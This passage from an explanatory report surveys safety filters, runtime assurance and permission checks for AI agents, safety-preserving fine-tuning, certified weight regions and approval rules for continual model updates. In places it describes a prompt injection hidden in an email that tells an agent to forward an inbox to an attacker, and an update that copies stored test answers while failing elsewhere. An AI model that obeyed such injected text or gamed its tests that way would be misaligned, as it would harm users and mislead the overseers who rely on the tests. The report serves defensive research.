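Here *α* is an increasing function with *α*(0) = 0. Far from the edge of the safe set, *h* is large and is allowed to fall quickly, but at the edge the right-hand side is zero, so *h* is not allowed to fall at all. Ames and colleagues prove that, under some smoothness conditions, a controller that always satisfies the inequality keeps the system inside the safe set. A filter can enforce the inequality by making the smallest possible change to the learner's command.

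For the car, *h* can be the distance that would remain after full braking, *d* − *v*²/(2 × 5), where *d* is the distance to the obstacle and *v* is the speed. If *α*(*h*) is 0.5*h* per second, the inequality limits the car's acceleration *a* to

*a* ≤ 5 × (0.5*h*/*v* − 1)

At 20 m/s, this gives the following limits:

| Distance to the obstacle | *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 2.5 m/s² |
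| 80 m | 40 m | 0 |
| 60 m | 20 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 40 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

At 100 m the learner can choose any acceleration, since its engine cannot exceed 2 m/s² anyway. At 80 m it may no longer speed up, and at 60 m it must brake at half strength. This gives passengers a smoother ride than a switch that waits and then brakes at full strength. The calculation leaves out the half-second delay, which would require an additional margin.

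### A test pilot attacks the limits

In September 2024, a team tested a filter based on barrier functions aboard the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, report 14 tests over five flights. They asked a human pilot to try to break the limits, much as a faulty AI pilot might. The backup was a level 180-degree turn, and the filter mixed it with the pilot's commands:

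command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup command

The mixing factor *λ* is close to 0 well inside the safe set and rises to 1 at its edge.

The aircraft stayed above its floor of 18,700 feet, below its ceiling of 22,700 feet and out of the forbidden airspace, even when the pilot banked hard towards it. The fourth limit required the load on the pilot to stay between 0.2 and 4 g, but the load went over by fractions of a g. The filter had capped the commanded load, relying on a simplified model of how the aircraft would follow the command. The real controls overshot. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 tests as successes and suggest an extra margin or a better model to prevent the overshoot.

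The tests show that the method works on a real jet, but they provide almost no evidence about rare failures. Commercial aviation requires the worst kinds of failure to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and no flight trial could confirm that. The safety argument therefore has to depend mainly on the proof and on how well its assumptions match the aircraft.

Auto GCAS has a much longer record. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) reports that it had saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s by 2023. But it contains no machine learning, and the pilots it supervises are already trying to avoid the ground. A learner whose reward favours flying low might reach the same limit far more often.

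Hobbs and colleagues (2023) describe ASTM F3269-21 and its predecessor, both issued by the international standards body ASTM, as the first recommendations for certifying runtime assurance. The earlier version covered unmanned aircraft and used the Simplex design. F3269-21 also allowed for filters that adjust commands gradually.

### What is the equivalent for an AI agent?

A language-model agent affects the outside world through tool calls, and ordinary code can check each call before it runs. An online shop could restrict refunds to the card used for the purchase, cap the total refunded each day, and require a person's approval before the agent deletes a customer's records. When a call fails a check, the fallback is usually to do nothing and pass the case to staff.

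A spending cap can have its own switching delay. Suppose the shop will accept a loss of at most £20,000 a day, and its bank confirms payments ten minutes late. The agent normally pays out very little in that time, but it could pay £1,000 a minute. A monitor that counts confirmed payments must stop the agent at £10,000, because another £10,000 may already be on its way. Having the code subtract each refund from the day's allowance before paying it would be better, because this removes the delay.

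These checks have to sit outside the model. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) gave three models lists of the tools they could use and told them not to use any others. These instructions failed to block up to 37 percent of adversarial attempts. A separate program that hid forbidden tools and checked every call reduced unauthorised calls to zero. That result assumes nobody has tampered with the list of tools or stolen the program's signing key, and it does not cover an agent that passes its task to another agent with wider permissions.

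Permission to use a tool is often too broad. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a simple list that allows a tool for sending money. The model can still choose any recipient, so the rule has to restrict the recipient too. *Agentao* (2026) allows a call, refuses it or refers it to a person, and applies its strictest safety checks before any ordinary rule can allow the call.

The right permissions also depend on the task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules for each request and revise them as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice emailed. The list says to summarise recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. One of those emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker.

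At first, the rules allow only a search for Alice's message. The list then shows that the agent needs to read other emails and post to Slack, so the language model proposes wider rules. A solver, a program that settles such logical questions exactly, checks whether each revision allows anything new. Any revision that does must be approved, but one that only removes permissions takes effect at once. For example, after the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the rules are narrowed to forbid messages to anyone else. Sending email to the attacker would require a new permission, which the attack cannot get without somebody's approval.

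Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on one set of tests and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on another. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, though with some models they completed slightly fewer. A cruder defence that removed whole tools reduced usefulness more and stopped fewer attacks.

These results assume a careless user who approves every new permission, so they depend partly on the rule-writing model's ability to resist manipulation. They are measurements on known attacks and not a verified bound. Shi and colleagues also tried other settings:

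| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Rules never change after the first request | Fewer attacks succeeded than with no defence |
| The system accepts every change | More tasks completed and fewer successful attacks than with unchanging rules |
| The system accepts only changes that remove permissions | Fewest successful attacks of the three automatic settings |
| A person reviews the first rules and every new permission | No successful attacks |

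Completely fixed rules performed worse than rules that could change, because they could not use what the agent learned during the task. However, Progent also lets an organisation set permanent rules, and no rule written for a single task can allow what these forbid. The shop could let its agent's permissions change with each case while keeping the refund cap fixed.

Only 6 percent of the changes needed approval, but if the shop's agent handled 1,000 cases a day with four changes in each, staff would get 240 requests a day and might soon approve them without reading them. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) addresses the same conflict between security and convenience. Its system treats all data from tools as untrusted by default, but developers and users can mark some as trusted so that the agent raises fewer alerts.

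### Harm that nobody specified

All these methods require someone to state the limits in advance. Hobbs and colleagues quote a description of specification as "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems. A rule against giving misleading medical advice is harder to specify than a rule against hitting the ground. Progent does not protect against attacks that change only what the agent writes to its user.

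One reply is that people can often list forbidden actions without being able to predict all their consequences. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) relies on this. Another is to list what the agent may do and block everything else. Progent, for example, blocks any call that matches no rule. This prevents many unforeseen harms, but it also blocks useful responses that the rules didn't anticipate. When the courier went bankrupt, an agent under such rules could not have invented a new kind of refund, and the shop would have needed staff to change the rules that day.

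The agent can also cause harm within its limits. If it has learned to refund damage claims without a photograph, its permissions still ensure that the money goes back to the original card, but a fraudster may own that card. A cap of £2,000 a day would still allow losses of up to £730,000 a year.

### When stopping is not safe

A car's fallback can usually be to stop, but an aeroplane in flight might have to circle in clear airspace instead. An AI agent that has moved half of a company's files to a new server may do more damage by stopping than by finishing. In some settings, nobody can verify any fallback in advance.

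*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that advance proof with checks during operation. The backup controller can be another neural network that proposes an escape plan. Before the primary controller's next action takes effect, the monitor checks that a safe plan will still exist after it. If the monitor cannot confirm one, the system follows the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions among groups of F-16s even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The approach still needs a safe plan to start with and an accurate way to check the next one. For the company's files, this could mean testing a backup copy before the agent moves anything.

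Limits can also conflict with each other. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how a filter can have no permissible command when the safety limits require more than the motors or control surfaces can deliver. For simple linear systems, the paper gives tests that detect this conflict beforehand.

Switching also creates hazards, because a system near its limit may pass control back and forth rapidly, which wears out machinery. Singletary's team saw a mild form of this when their pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit and the jet bobbed up and down. They could have damped the motion by giving the pilot less control near the limit, but chose not to. A latched switch can also help by keeping the backup in control until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until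 the aircraft is clear of the ground.

False alarms can lead people to turn a protection off. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn off Auto GCAS. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and preventing collisions third, and they disabled it during landing and aerial refuelling. Limits on an agent need similar care. If the shop's code blocks a refund after the agent has already cancelled the order, the customer has neither the goods nor the money. The code should therefore check both steps before the agent takes the first one.

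### What a shield can hide

Anisimov and colleagues object that a learner behind a shield can forget how to behave safely without anyone noticing, because the shield keeps correcting it. They add that shielding does not show that the updated learner is safe on its own. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that a high blocking rate in a self-evolving agent doesn't show whether anyone has repaired the cause of the attacks or the system is only stopping them.

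This matters because real monitors can fail. Suppose a broken sensor or a false assumption makes a monitor fail once in every 1,000 times it should act. If the learner attempts ten dangerous actions a year, one gets through about once a century. If the learner deteriorates until it attempts 1,000 a year, about one gets through every year, but the record would show no accidents for most of that decline.

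Operators would see the change much sooner in the monitor's log if they counted interventions and treated a rise as a fault in the learner. They can also use the interventions for training. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the learner after an unsafe command triggers the backup, then returns control to the learner. In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently. But retraining has to penalise the blocked action. If the training program discards it, as Cursor's did with broken tool calls, the learner isn't trained to stop attempting it.

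Retraining can also make the learner forget something else, so the shield has to stay in place. As an alternative to shielding, Anisimov and colleagues propose limiting the learner's weights instead of its actions, so that an update cannot remove the safe behaviour it has already learned.

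## Can an update be proved safe before it is installed?

If a developer could prove that every set of weights inside some region is safe, training could move the weights anywhere in that region without undoing the safe behaviour. Researchers have found useful regions of this kind for small networks and for the last layer of larger ones, but not yet for a whole language model. Most work on language models aims only to make forgetting less likely.

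### Making a model forget less

Ordinary fine-tuning has no term that penalises the loss of an old behaviour. The standard remedies add one.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) makes it expensive to change the weights that mattered most for the old behaviour. A program first gives each weight *i* an importance *F*ᵢ, based on how sensitive the old task's loss is to that weight. Training then minimises

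new task's loss + (*λ*/2) × sum of *F*ᵢ × (change in weight *i*)²

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. If *λ* is 1, moving a weight of importance 100 by 0.1 costs 0.5, while the same move costs only 0.005 for a weight of importance 1. Training therefore prefers to change unimportant weights. But if moving the important weight lowers the new task's loss by 0.6, training will pay the 0.5 and the model may forget.

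Other methods keep some old examples. Dark experience replay (DER) stores harmful requests along with the raw scores that the safe model gave to possible next words, and penalises the new model when its scores differ. A-GEM uses stored examples to correct each training step. If the new data would move two weights by (1, −2) and the safety examples would move them by (0, 1), A-GEM removes the change to the second weight because it works against safety, and applies (1, 0). Learning without forgetting (LwF) stores no old examples and instead keeps the model's internal activity on the new data close to that of the old model.

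*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on Llama-2-7B. The researchers gave the model safety training with 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 examples of school mathematics. In a second test, a tenth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. The methods that rely on stored examples used 250 stored examples.

| Method | Attack success after harmless training | Attack success after poisoned training | Mathematics problems solved after harmless training |
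|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 24.8% |
| EWC | 44.8% | not tested | 23.8% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 2.7% | 20.4% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | 22.6% |
| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 22.0% |

EWC did worst at keeping the model safe, and when the new task was programming, it also cut the model's score from 20.7 to 8.5 percent. LwF did well until the share of harmful examples reached 20 percent, when attack success rose to 55.6 percent. DER held attack success to 3.5 percent at that share. With only 50 stored examples, it also held attack success to 3.5 percent when 10 percent of examples were harmful.

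DER made the model safer but also more likely to refuse harmless requests. After poisoned training, the model refused 14.4 percent of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 1.3 percent for ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0 percent for LwF. An online shop that used DER to protect its AI agent might find the agent turning away customers who ask how to report a stolen card.

### Leaving out the examples that do the damage

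A company that adapts another developer's model has no safety examples to store if it never received them. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) filter the new data instead. Each training example has a gradient, which determines the direction and size of the change the example would make to the model's weights. Their program discards the examples in each batch that have unusual losses, then trains on the 20% of the batch whose gradients are closest to the median size.

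They trained three models on four tasks in a row: general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the four stages.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random selection | EWC | Selection by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 31.1% | 17.4% | 10.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2% | 31.9% | 40.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 11.8% | 14.1% | 6.0% |

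Random selection helped much less, so using fewer examples does not fully explain the benefit. EWC was again unreliable. On a second set of attacks on the Llama model, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning (31.0 percent compared with 27.8 percent), while gradient-based selection lowered the rate to 5.0 percent.

The harmful examples were rather ordinary. In a sample of 10,000, the examples with the largest gradients had answers averaging 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 for those near the middle. Many asked the model to classify something or answer a closed question. A chat model tends to write at length, so training it to give a one-word answer requires a large change even when the subject is harmless. Capping each gradient barely helped, which suggests that the choice of examples matters more than the size of the steps.

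The method needs 51 percent more computation, and nearly one attack in five on Llama still succeeded. The rates also varied widely between stages.

Bach and colleagues draw on earlier work that found safe models sit in a "safety basin", a region of weight space where small random changes leave refusals intact. Safety collapses abruptly at the edge of the basin. They estimate the basin's size by moving the weights in 100 random directions and measuring how often attacks succeed. This is a reasonable way to compare two models, but it can't guarantee that an update is safe. A guarantee has to cover the worst direction, and 100 random directions leave almost all of a space with billions of dimensions unexplored. Training also does not move the weights in random directions.

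### A box around the weights

A certified parameter region is a set of weights, each of which provably meets a specification. For example, suppose a model with a single weight *w* outputs *w* × *x*, and the output must stay above 1.5 when *x* is 2. The interval from 0.8 to 1.2 is a certified region because every weight in it gives an output between 1.6 and 2.4. A weight of 0.7 gives 1.4, which fails.

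Training now produces an update that would change *w* from 1.0 to 0.7. A program replaces 0.7 with the nearest permitted value, 0.8, and installs that. This replacement is called projection. The result needs no new test, whether the update came from good data, a software bug or an attacker.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, turn this idea into a general definition. An update mechanism *M* takes the current weights *θ* and some new data *D*′, and returns a change to the weights. A function *φ* scores the updated model on a case from the old task, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The mechanism is *δ*-safe if, for every possible *D*′,

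average of *φ*(*θ* + *M*(*θ*, *D*′), *x*, *y*) over the old task's cases ≤ *δ*

where *x* is the input and *y* the correct answer. With *δ* at 0.05, no new data whatsoever can push the error on the old task above 5 percent.

This definition covers every update, including updates from data that an attacker chose, whereas an ordinary test covers only one. It requires the starting model to be good enough already. It doesn't guarantee anything about the new task, and a mechanism that never changes the model satisfies it. The difficulty is therefore finding a region large enough for the model to learn something.

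The paper calls such a region a "locally invariant domain". In practice it is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each weight. *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022) had introduced such boxes in a method called InterContiNet. The sets of weights that suit each task have irregular shapes, and working out where they overlap is NP-hard, which means no known fast method always works. The overlap between boxes is easy to compute. If one task permits weights from 0.8 to 1.2 and the next permits 1.1 to 1.6, both permit 1.1 to 1.2. The model keeps all its old guarantees, but the range of weights it can use to learn new tasks keeps shrinking.

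### Checking every model in the box at once

A box for 100 weights has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, far too many to test. Interval bound propagation avoids this by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. To add two ranges, the program adds their lower ends together and their upper ends together. To multiply them, it multiplies each end of one range by each end of the other and keeps the smallest and largest of the four products.

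At the last layer, each possible answer has a range of scores. Suppose a hate-speech classifier is given an abusive message. Over the whole box, the score for "hate" lies between 2.1 and 3.0, and the score for "not hate" lies between 0.5 and 1.9. The lowest score for "hate" is higher than the highest score for "not hate", so every model in the box classifies the message correctly. The program repeats the calculation for each example in a sample and counts the ones it cannot certify. This takes about four times as much computation as running the model normally.

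The calculated ranges always include every possible output, but they can be much wider than necessary. Suppose the output 2*w* from the earlier example feeds two later parts of a network. One triples it, the other doubles it, and the last step subtracts the second result from the first. The true output is still 2*w*, between 1.6 and 2.4. Interval arithmetic gives a range of 4.8 to 7.2 for the first part and 3.2 to 4.8 for the second, then subtracts them as if they could vary independently, which gives 0 to 4. Every model in the box still passes the requirement of 1.5, but this calculation can no longer prove it.

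To find a large box, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues maximise

size of the box + *λ* × (*δ* − upper bound on the error)

A program alternates between changing the limits of the box to increase this total and raising the multiplier *λ* when the error bound exceeds *δ*, which increases the penalty for violations. Accuracy changes in jumps as answers flip from right to wrong, so the search instead uses the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, and a final check uses true accuracy.

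InterContiNet starts with a large box and shrinks it until the accuracy is acceptable. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, its boxes often collapse to almost nothing.

The largest box is rarely the most useful, because the search keeps widening the limits on weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights that the next task needs stay nearly fixed. The researchers therefore save boxes during the search and let the next round of training choose among them. Knowing something about the next task helps even more. In one test with handwritten digits, accuracy on the second task was 20 percent with an ordinary box. When the search used a few examples from that task to decide which weights to free, accuracy rose to 73 percent, though it varied a good deal between runs.

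### What the experiments certified

The certified accuracy is a lower bound for every model in the box, so it is lower than the accuracy measured after an actual update. The researchers tested image classification, hate speech classification, and sentiment classification in several languages.

| Experiment | Weights that could change | Measured accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, learned two at a time | All of a small network with three layers | Competitive with EWC and LwF in the hardest version | A floor that stayed useful across tasks, where InterContiNet's boxes tended to collapse |
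| Photographs of animals and vehicles | Only the final classifier | Better than the other methods at telling animals from vehicles across new tasks | Below the accuracy that the other methods actually reached |
| Hate speech, adapted to five new datasets | One layer on top of a frozen language model | Sometimes slightly lower on the new data, sometimes level with EWC | Often a substantial share of the original accuracy |
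| Sentiment, adapted from English to other languages | One layer on top of a frozen language model | About level with EWC, occasionally better | A useful floor on the original task in the reported languages |

In the hardest digit test, the network had to choose among all the digits it had seen so far. Every method lost accuracy as the tasks accumulated. Storing old examples helped, because the program could draw a new box around the current weights instead of relying on the overlap of the old boxes. With up to 15,000 stored examples, the certified method beat A-GEM.

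In the photograph test, an unproved method's measured accuracy was higher than the proved method's guaranteed minimum, so a developer who judged the proved method only by that minimum might have preferred the unproved one. But the measured accuracy describes one trained model and could fall after the next update, while the guaranteed minimum would not change.

The language experiments are the closest to a real product. Large models from companies such as OpenAI and Alibaba turned each text into a list of numbers, which a small classifier then read. The large models never changed, and the box covered only the classifier. The proof therefore covers how well the classifier recognises abuse or sentiment, not what the language models would write.

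The extra training time was modest for such small networks. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds, including 13 seconds to find the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet.

### How many examples does a certificate need?

A certificate based on 1,000 past refund claims says little by itself about the next million. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues therefore add a safety margin based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true one. If the sample has *N* examples, each scored 0 or 1, and the developer accepts a probability *β* of a false certificate, the requirement is

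worst-case error on the sample ≤ *δ* − √(ln(1/*β*) / (2*N*))

If the shop wants to certify with 99 percent confidence that its guardrail will misjudge at most 5 percent of claims like last year's, then *δ* is 0.05 and *β* is 0.01.

| Examples in the sample | Margin | Highest error allowed on the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.8 points | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 points | 3.5% |
| 100,000 | 0.5 points | 4.5% |

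With fewer than 922 examples, the shop could not certify the limit even if the sample contained no errors. The requirement is this strict partly because the formula has to work for any score with a fixed range. For answers that are simply right or wrong, an exact calculation would allow an error rate of 3.4 percent on 1,000 examples.

This error is a worst-case figure for the whole box, since each example counts as wrong if any model in the box might get it wrong. A single margin therefore covers all of those models, and the shop could update its guardrail a thousand times inside the box without needing a fresh sample.

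However, the formula assumes that the examples were not used to choose the box. The search widens the box until it only just passes on the examples it is given, so the box is fitted to them and may fail on others. The main text of *Provably Safe Model Updates* calls for examples held out of training, but the algorithm in its appendix computes the box from the same data that trained the model. A certificate from those data would be true of them, but the formula could not extend it to new cases.

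The remedy is to choose the box with one set of examples and certify it with another. If the developer wants to be free to use any of ten saved boxes, each should get a tenth of the permitted risk. On 10,000 fresh examples, this lowers the highest allowed error only slightly, from 3.5 to 3.1 percent. The developer must not shrink a box that failed, test it again on the same examples and report only the success.

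### Safe actions on a frozen lake

Reinforcement learning makes sampling harder because the situations an agent meets depend on what it does. If an update sends a robot down a different corridor, the old sample no longer represents the situations it meets.

In SafeAdapt, Anisimov and colleagues avoid this problem by listing situations instead of sampling them. Engineers supply a rule that marks unsafe actions, such as stepping towards an adjacent hole. A program then lists every state with at least one unsafe action and searches for a box of weights within which the agent's preferred action is safe in all of those states. Because the list is complete, the guarantee needs no margin for sampling error.

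The search again needs a smooth quantity, so it uses the total probability that the agent gives to safe actions. Suppose two of three actions are safe. An agent that gives them probabilities of 0.38 and 0.23 puts 61 percent on safe actions, but its most likely action is the unsafe one, at 0.39. If the safe total exceeds two-thirds, the most likely action must be safe, because at least one safe action has a probability above one-third and the unsafe action's is below that. With *m* safe actions, the total must exceed *m*/(*m* + 1) to guarantee this.

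The proof assumes that the list of states and actions is finite, that every listed state has a safe action, that the original agent passes the test, and that the agent always takes the action it rates highest. Many language models don't meet the last assumption because they choose partly at random, so a rare unsafe choice remains possible even when a safe one is more likely.

Anisimov and colleagues ran their tests on two small grid games, with ten runs of each. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a grid of 16 squares without falling into a hole, then learn a version with the holes in different places. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect good apples and avoid bad ones, and their positions change in the second version. Except in the last column, the figures below describe how the agent behaved on the original version after learning the new one.

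| Game and method | Risky states handled safely | Runs without an unsafe step | Average reward on the original version | Average reward on the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, no protection | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, EWC | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple, no protection | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Poisoned Apple, EWC | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
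| Poisoned Apple, SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In Frozen Lake, a little forgetting was enough to cause accidents. The unprotected agent still chose safely in 88 percent of the risky states, but its usual route passed through one where it did not, and nine in ten runs ended in an accident. In Poisoned Apple, none of the agents took a bad apple, so SafeAdapt's advantage there lies in states that they did not visit.

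SafeAdapt preserved safety better than skill. On the original version of Poisoned Apple, the agent earned 1.96 before the update and only 0.91 after it, no more than the unprotected agent. An agent can satisfy the rule by avoiding bad apples even if it forgets how to find good ones. On a larger lake of 64 squares, the safety guarantee held, but success on the new version fell from 100 to 88 percent, probably because the box left the agent less room to learn.

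The rule for unsafe actions covers only what happens one step ahead. That is enough on a lake where the agent can always turn away from a hole, but not for a car that has to start braking early. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the rule from a shield, which covers more steps ahead.

### Why whole language models are out of reach

The Frozen Lake agent has fewer than 6,000 weights. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model by current standards, has more than a million times as many, and its depth creates a further problem.

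Under the earlier requirement that the output stay above 1.5 when the input is 2, a single weight that starts at 1 can fall by almost 0.25. If ten such weights multiply the input one after another, and all of them may fall together, each can fall by less than 0.03, since 0.97¹⁰ is below 0.75. With a hundred weights, each can fall by less than 0.003. These limits would shrink as weights are added even if the output ranges were computed exactly, and interval arithmetic shrinks them further because the overestimates from each layer feed into the next.

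A change in an early layer passes through all the later ones, so the search gives early layers the least room to change. In a deep network they can become effectively frozen, so that only the last few layers can still learn. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the method can, in principle, handle a model of any size. For a large model, though, the certified box might be so narrow that projection cancels almost everything the model has learned from the new data. Tighter methods of calculating the ranges take more computation.

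The property is also harder to state for a language model. A classifier gives one answer, which is right or wrong, but a language model writes a refusal token by token, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. A proof would have to follow the ranges through every step, for all the ways a person might phrase a harmful request.

One possible shortcut is to find the weights responsible for safe behaviour and freeze only those. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested four methods meant to find them. They ran each method with ten sets of harmful requests and compared the weights it identified. They could not reproduce the results of one method. For the others, the share of weights identified with all ten sets was mostly between 28 and 72 percent, but 1 percent in one case. After they removed the weights that also matter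 for ordinary requests, the overlap never exceeded 37 percent.

This measure is strict. If each set of requests identified a random 90 percent of the same true region, only about 35 percent of that region would appear in all ten results, so the results don't rule out a common core. But a developer who froze the weights found with one set could easily miss many that another set would have identified.

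*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) limits how much a language model's loss on a set of safety examples may rise during fine-tuning. Unlike EWC's penalty, this limit cannot be outweighed by progress on the new task, but it covers only the chosen examples and must be enforced again in each round of training.

*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) proves a bound on how much an update can change a model's refusals. Its method is designed to preserve a circuit, a small part of the network that seems to produce them. If a quantity called the anchor loss stays below *ε*, the average probability of refusing harmful requests changes by at most *C*√*ε*, where *C* is a constant that depends partly on the circuit's size. Halving the permitted change therefore requires a loss four times smaller. The proof does not guarantee that training will keep the anchor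 loss that small. It also does not show that the circuit controls refusals, which the paper examines through causal experiments.

### What a certificate leaves out

Certified regions could be useful soonest for small classifiers, which include many guardrails. The shop could certify a box for the last layer of its guardrail and let that layer learn from each day's reports. If fraudsters filed thousands of false reports, they could push the weights to the edge of the box but no further, and the guardrail would still recognise the certified share of last year's frauds. The adaptive defences described earlier lack this protection against poisoning. Another company could also check that an updated guardrail was still inside the box by comparing each weight with its limits, without seeing customer data.

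However, the promise covers only last year's frauds. If fraudsters invent a new trick, a guardrail inside its box may miss every instance. The box may even stop the guardrail from learning to catch it, and the shop would then have to approve a new box or accept the missed fraud.

An average can also hide a serious failure. If forged bank letters make up 3 percent of the sample, a guardrail could start to accept all of them and still keep its total error below 5 percent. The shop would need a separate limit for each kind of fraud that matters, and enough examples to certify each one. At 99 percent confidence, Hoeffding's formula would require at least 922 forged letters for a 5 percent limit, and the shop may never have seen that many.

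A certificate for the weights also doesn't cover changes elsewhere in the system. The weights stay the same when the shop's agent stores the note "Refund damaged goods at once, without a photograph", when a supplier changes the refund tool, or when an employee rewrites the agent's instructions.

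## How should operators test, release and undo a stream of updates?

Without a proof that covers the whole system, operators have to test each new version and decide whether to release it. A good test result is reasonable evidence about one release, but much weaker evidence about a long series. If Cursor's five-hour cycle ran all year, it would produce about 1,750 versions.

### Choosing what to compare with

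If tests allow each update to score one point worse than the version before it, twenty updates can lose twenty points while passing every test. Drug researchers call the same problem in drug trials bio-creep, which happens when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the most recently approved one.

In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated the same problem in diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. An update was acceptable if it improved one measure and lowered the other by no more than 5 percentage points.

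In one simulation, the manufacturer kept proposing versions that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, swapping the measures each time. Each update improved one measure, but every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then switched between worsening and improving every ten rounds. The table shows final sensitivity; specificity was almost the same.

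| Approval rule | Proposals that keep getting worse | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version for ever | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each new version only with the previous one allowed the drift. Comparing it only with the first version prevented the drift, but when the first version was poor, the software could lose much of what it had gained since. The last rule did well in both cases because it required each new version to stay within 5 points of the best version so far.

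This stricter rule required more evidence, so patients waited longer for good updates. When every proposal improved both measures by 4 points, average sensitivity over the whole run was 75.3 percent, compared with 77.1 percent under the rule based only on the last version.

A fixed reference version is only useful if the measurements stay comparable. Many developers use an AI model as a judge to grade answers, and its supplier may update it too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five such version changes in models that grade essays. All five changed how severely the model graded, in no consistent direction. After a supplier updates the judge, the operator should have it grade the reference version's answers again instead of comparing new grades with old ones.

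*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a frozen set of important test cases, including past failures, that runs automatically whenever the model, its prompts or its documents change. This is a good way to catch the return of a known fault, but if developers keep seeing results from the same cases, they will gradually fit the system to them. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) gives the extreme example of an update that copies the right decision on every stored case and makes the wrong one everywhere else. Operators therefore also need to run both the new version and the reference version on fresh cases.

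### When bad updates pass by luck

Suppose a test wrongly passes 5 percent of bad updates. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of *G* bad updates passes is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^*G*

If a test has a 5 percent chance of passing each bad update, independently of the others, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 bad updates will pass. At that rate, if one in ten of Cursor's 1,750 yearly versions were bad, about nine bad ones would pass each year.

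An error budget limits the total risk. An operator who plans 20 updates and accepts a 5 percent chance of ever releasing a bad one can allow each test a 0.25 percent chance of error. If there is no planned end, the shares have to shrink. Sun and colleagues give update number *r* the share

*δ*ᵣ = 6*δ* / (π²*r*²)

where *δ* is the total budget. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the shares never add up to more than *δ*, however many updates follow. (They also reserve a small part of the budget for uncertainty about the reference version.)

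Later updates need stronger evidence, but the number of extra trials grows slowly. The table lists how many failure-free trials an operator would need to show that an update fails less than once in 1,000 trials, with a total budget of 5 percent.

| Update | Permitted chance of error | Trials without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 3,500 |
| 10th | 0.03% | 8,100 |
| 100th | 0.0003% | 12,700 |
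| 1,750th | 0.000001% | 18,400 |

The last update needs only about five times as many trials as the first, but the year's total is about 29 million. That is too many for human reviewers, though a simulator might be able to run them.

Sun and colleagues tested their method on two AI agents that analyse data. One decided whether a drug product was equivalent to a reference product, and the other decided whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. They aimed to keep the false positive rate at or below 5 percent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 proposed an update to each agent in each of ten rounds, and Sun and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times. They tested each version on newly simulated data for which the right answer was "no".

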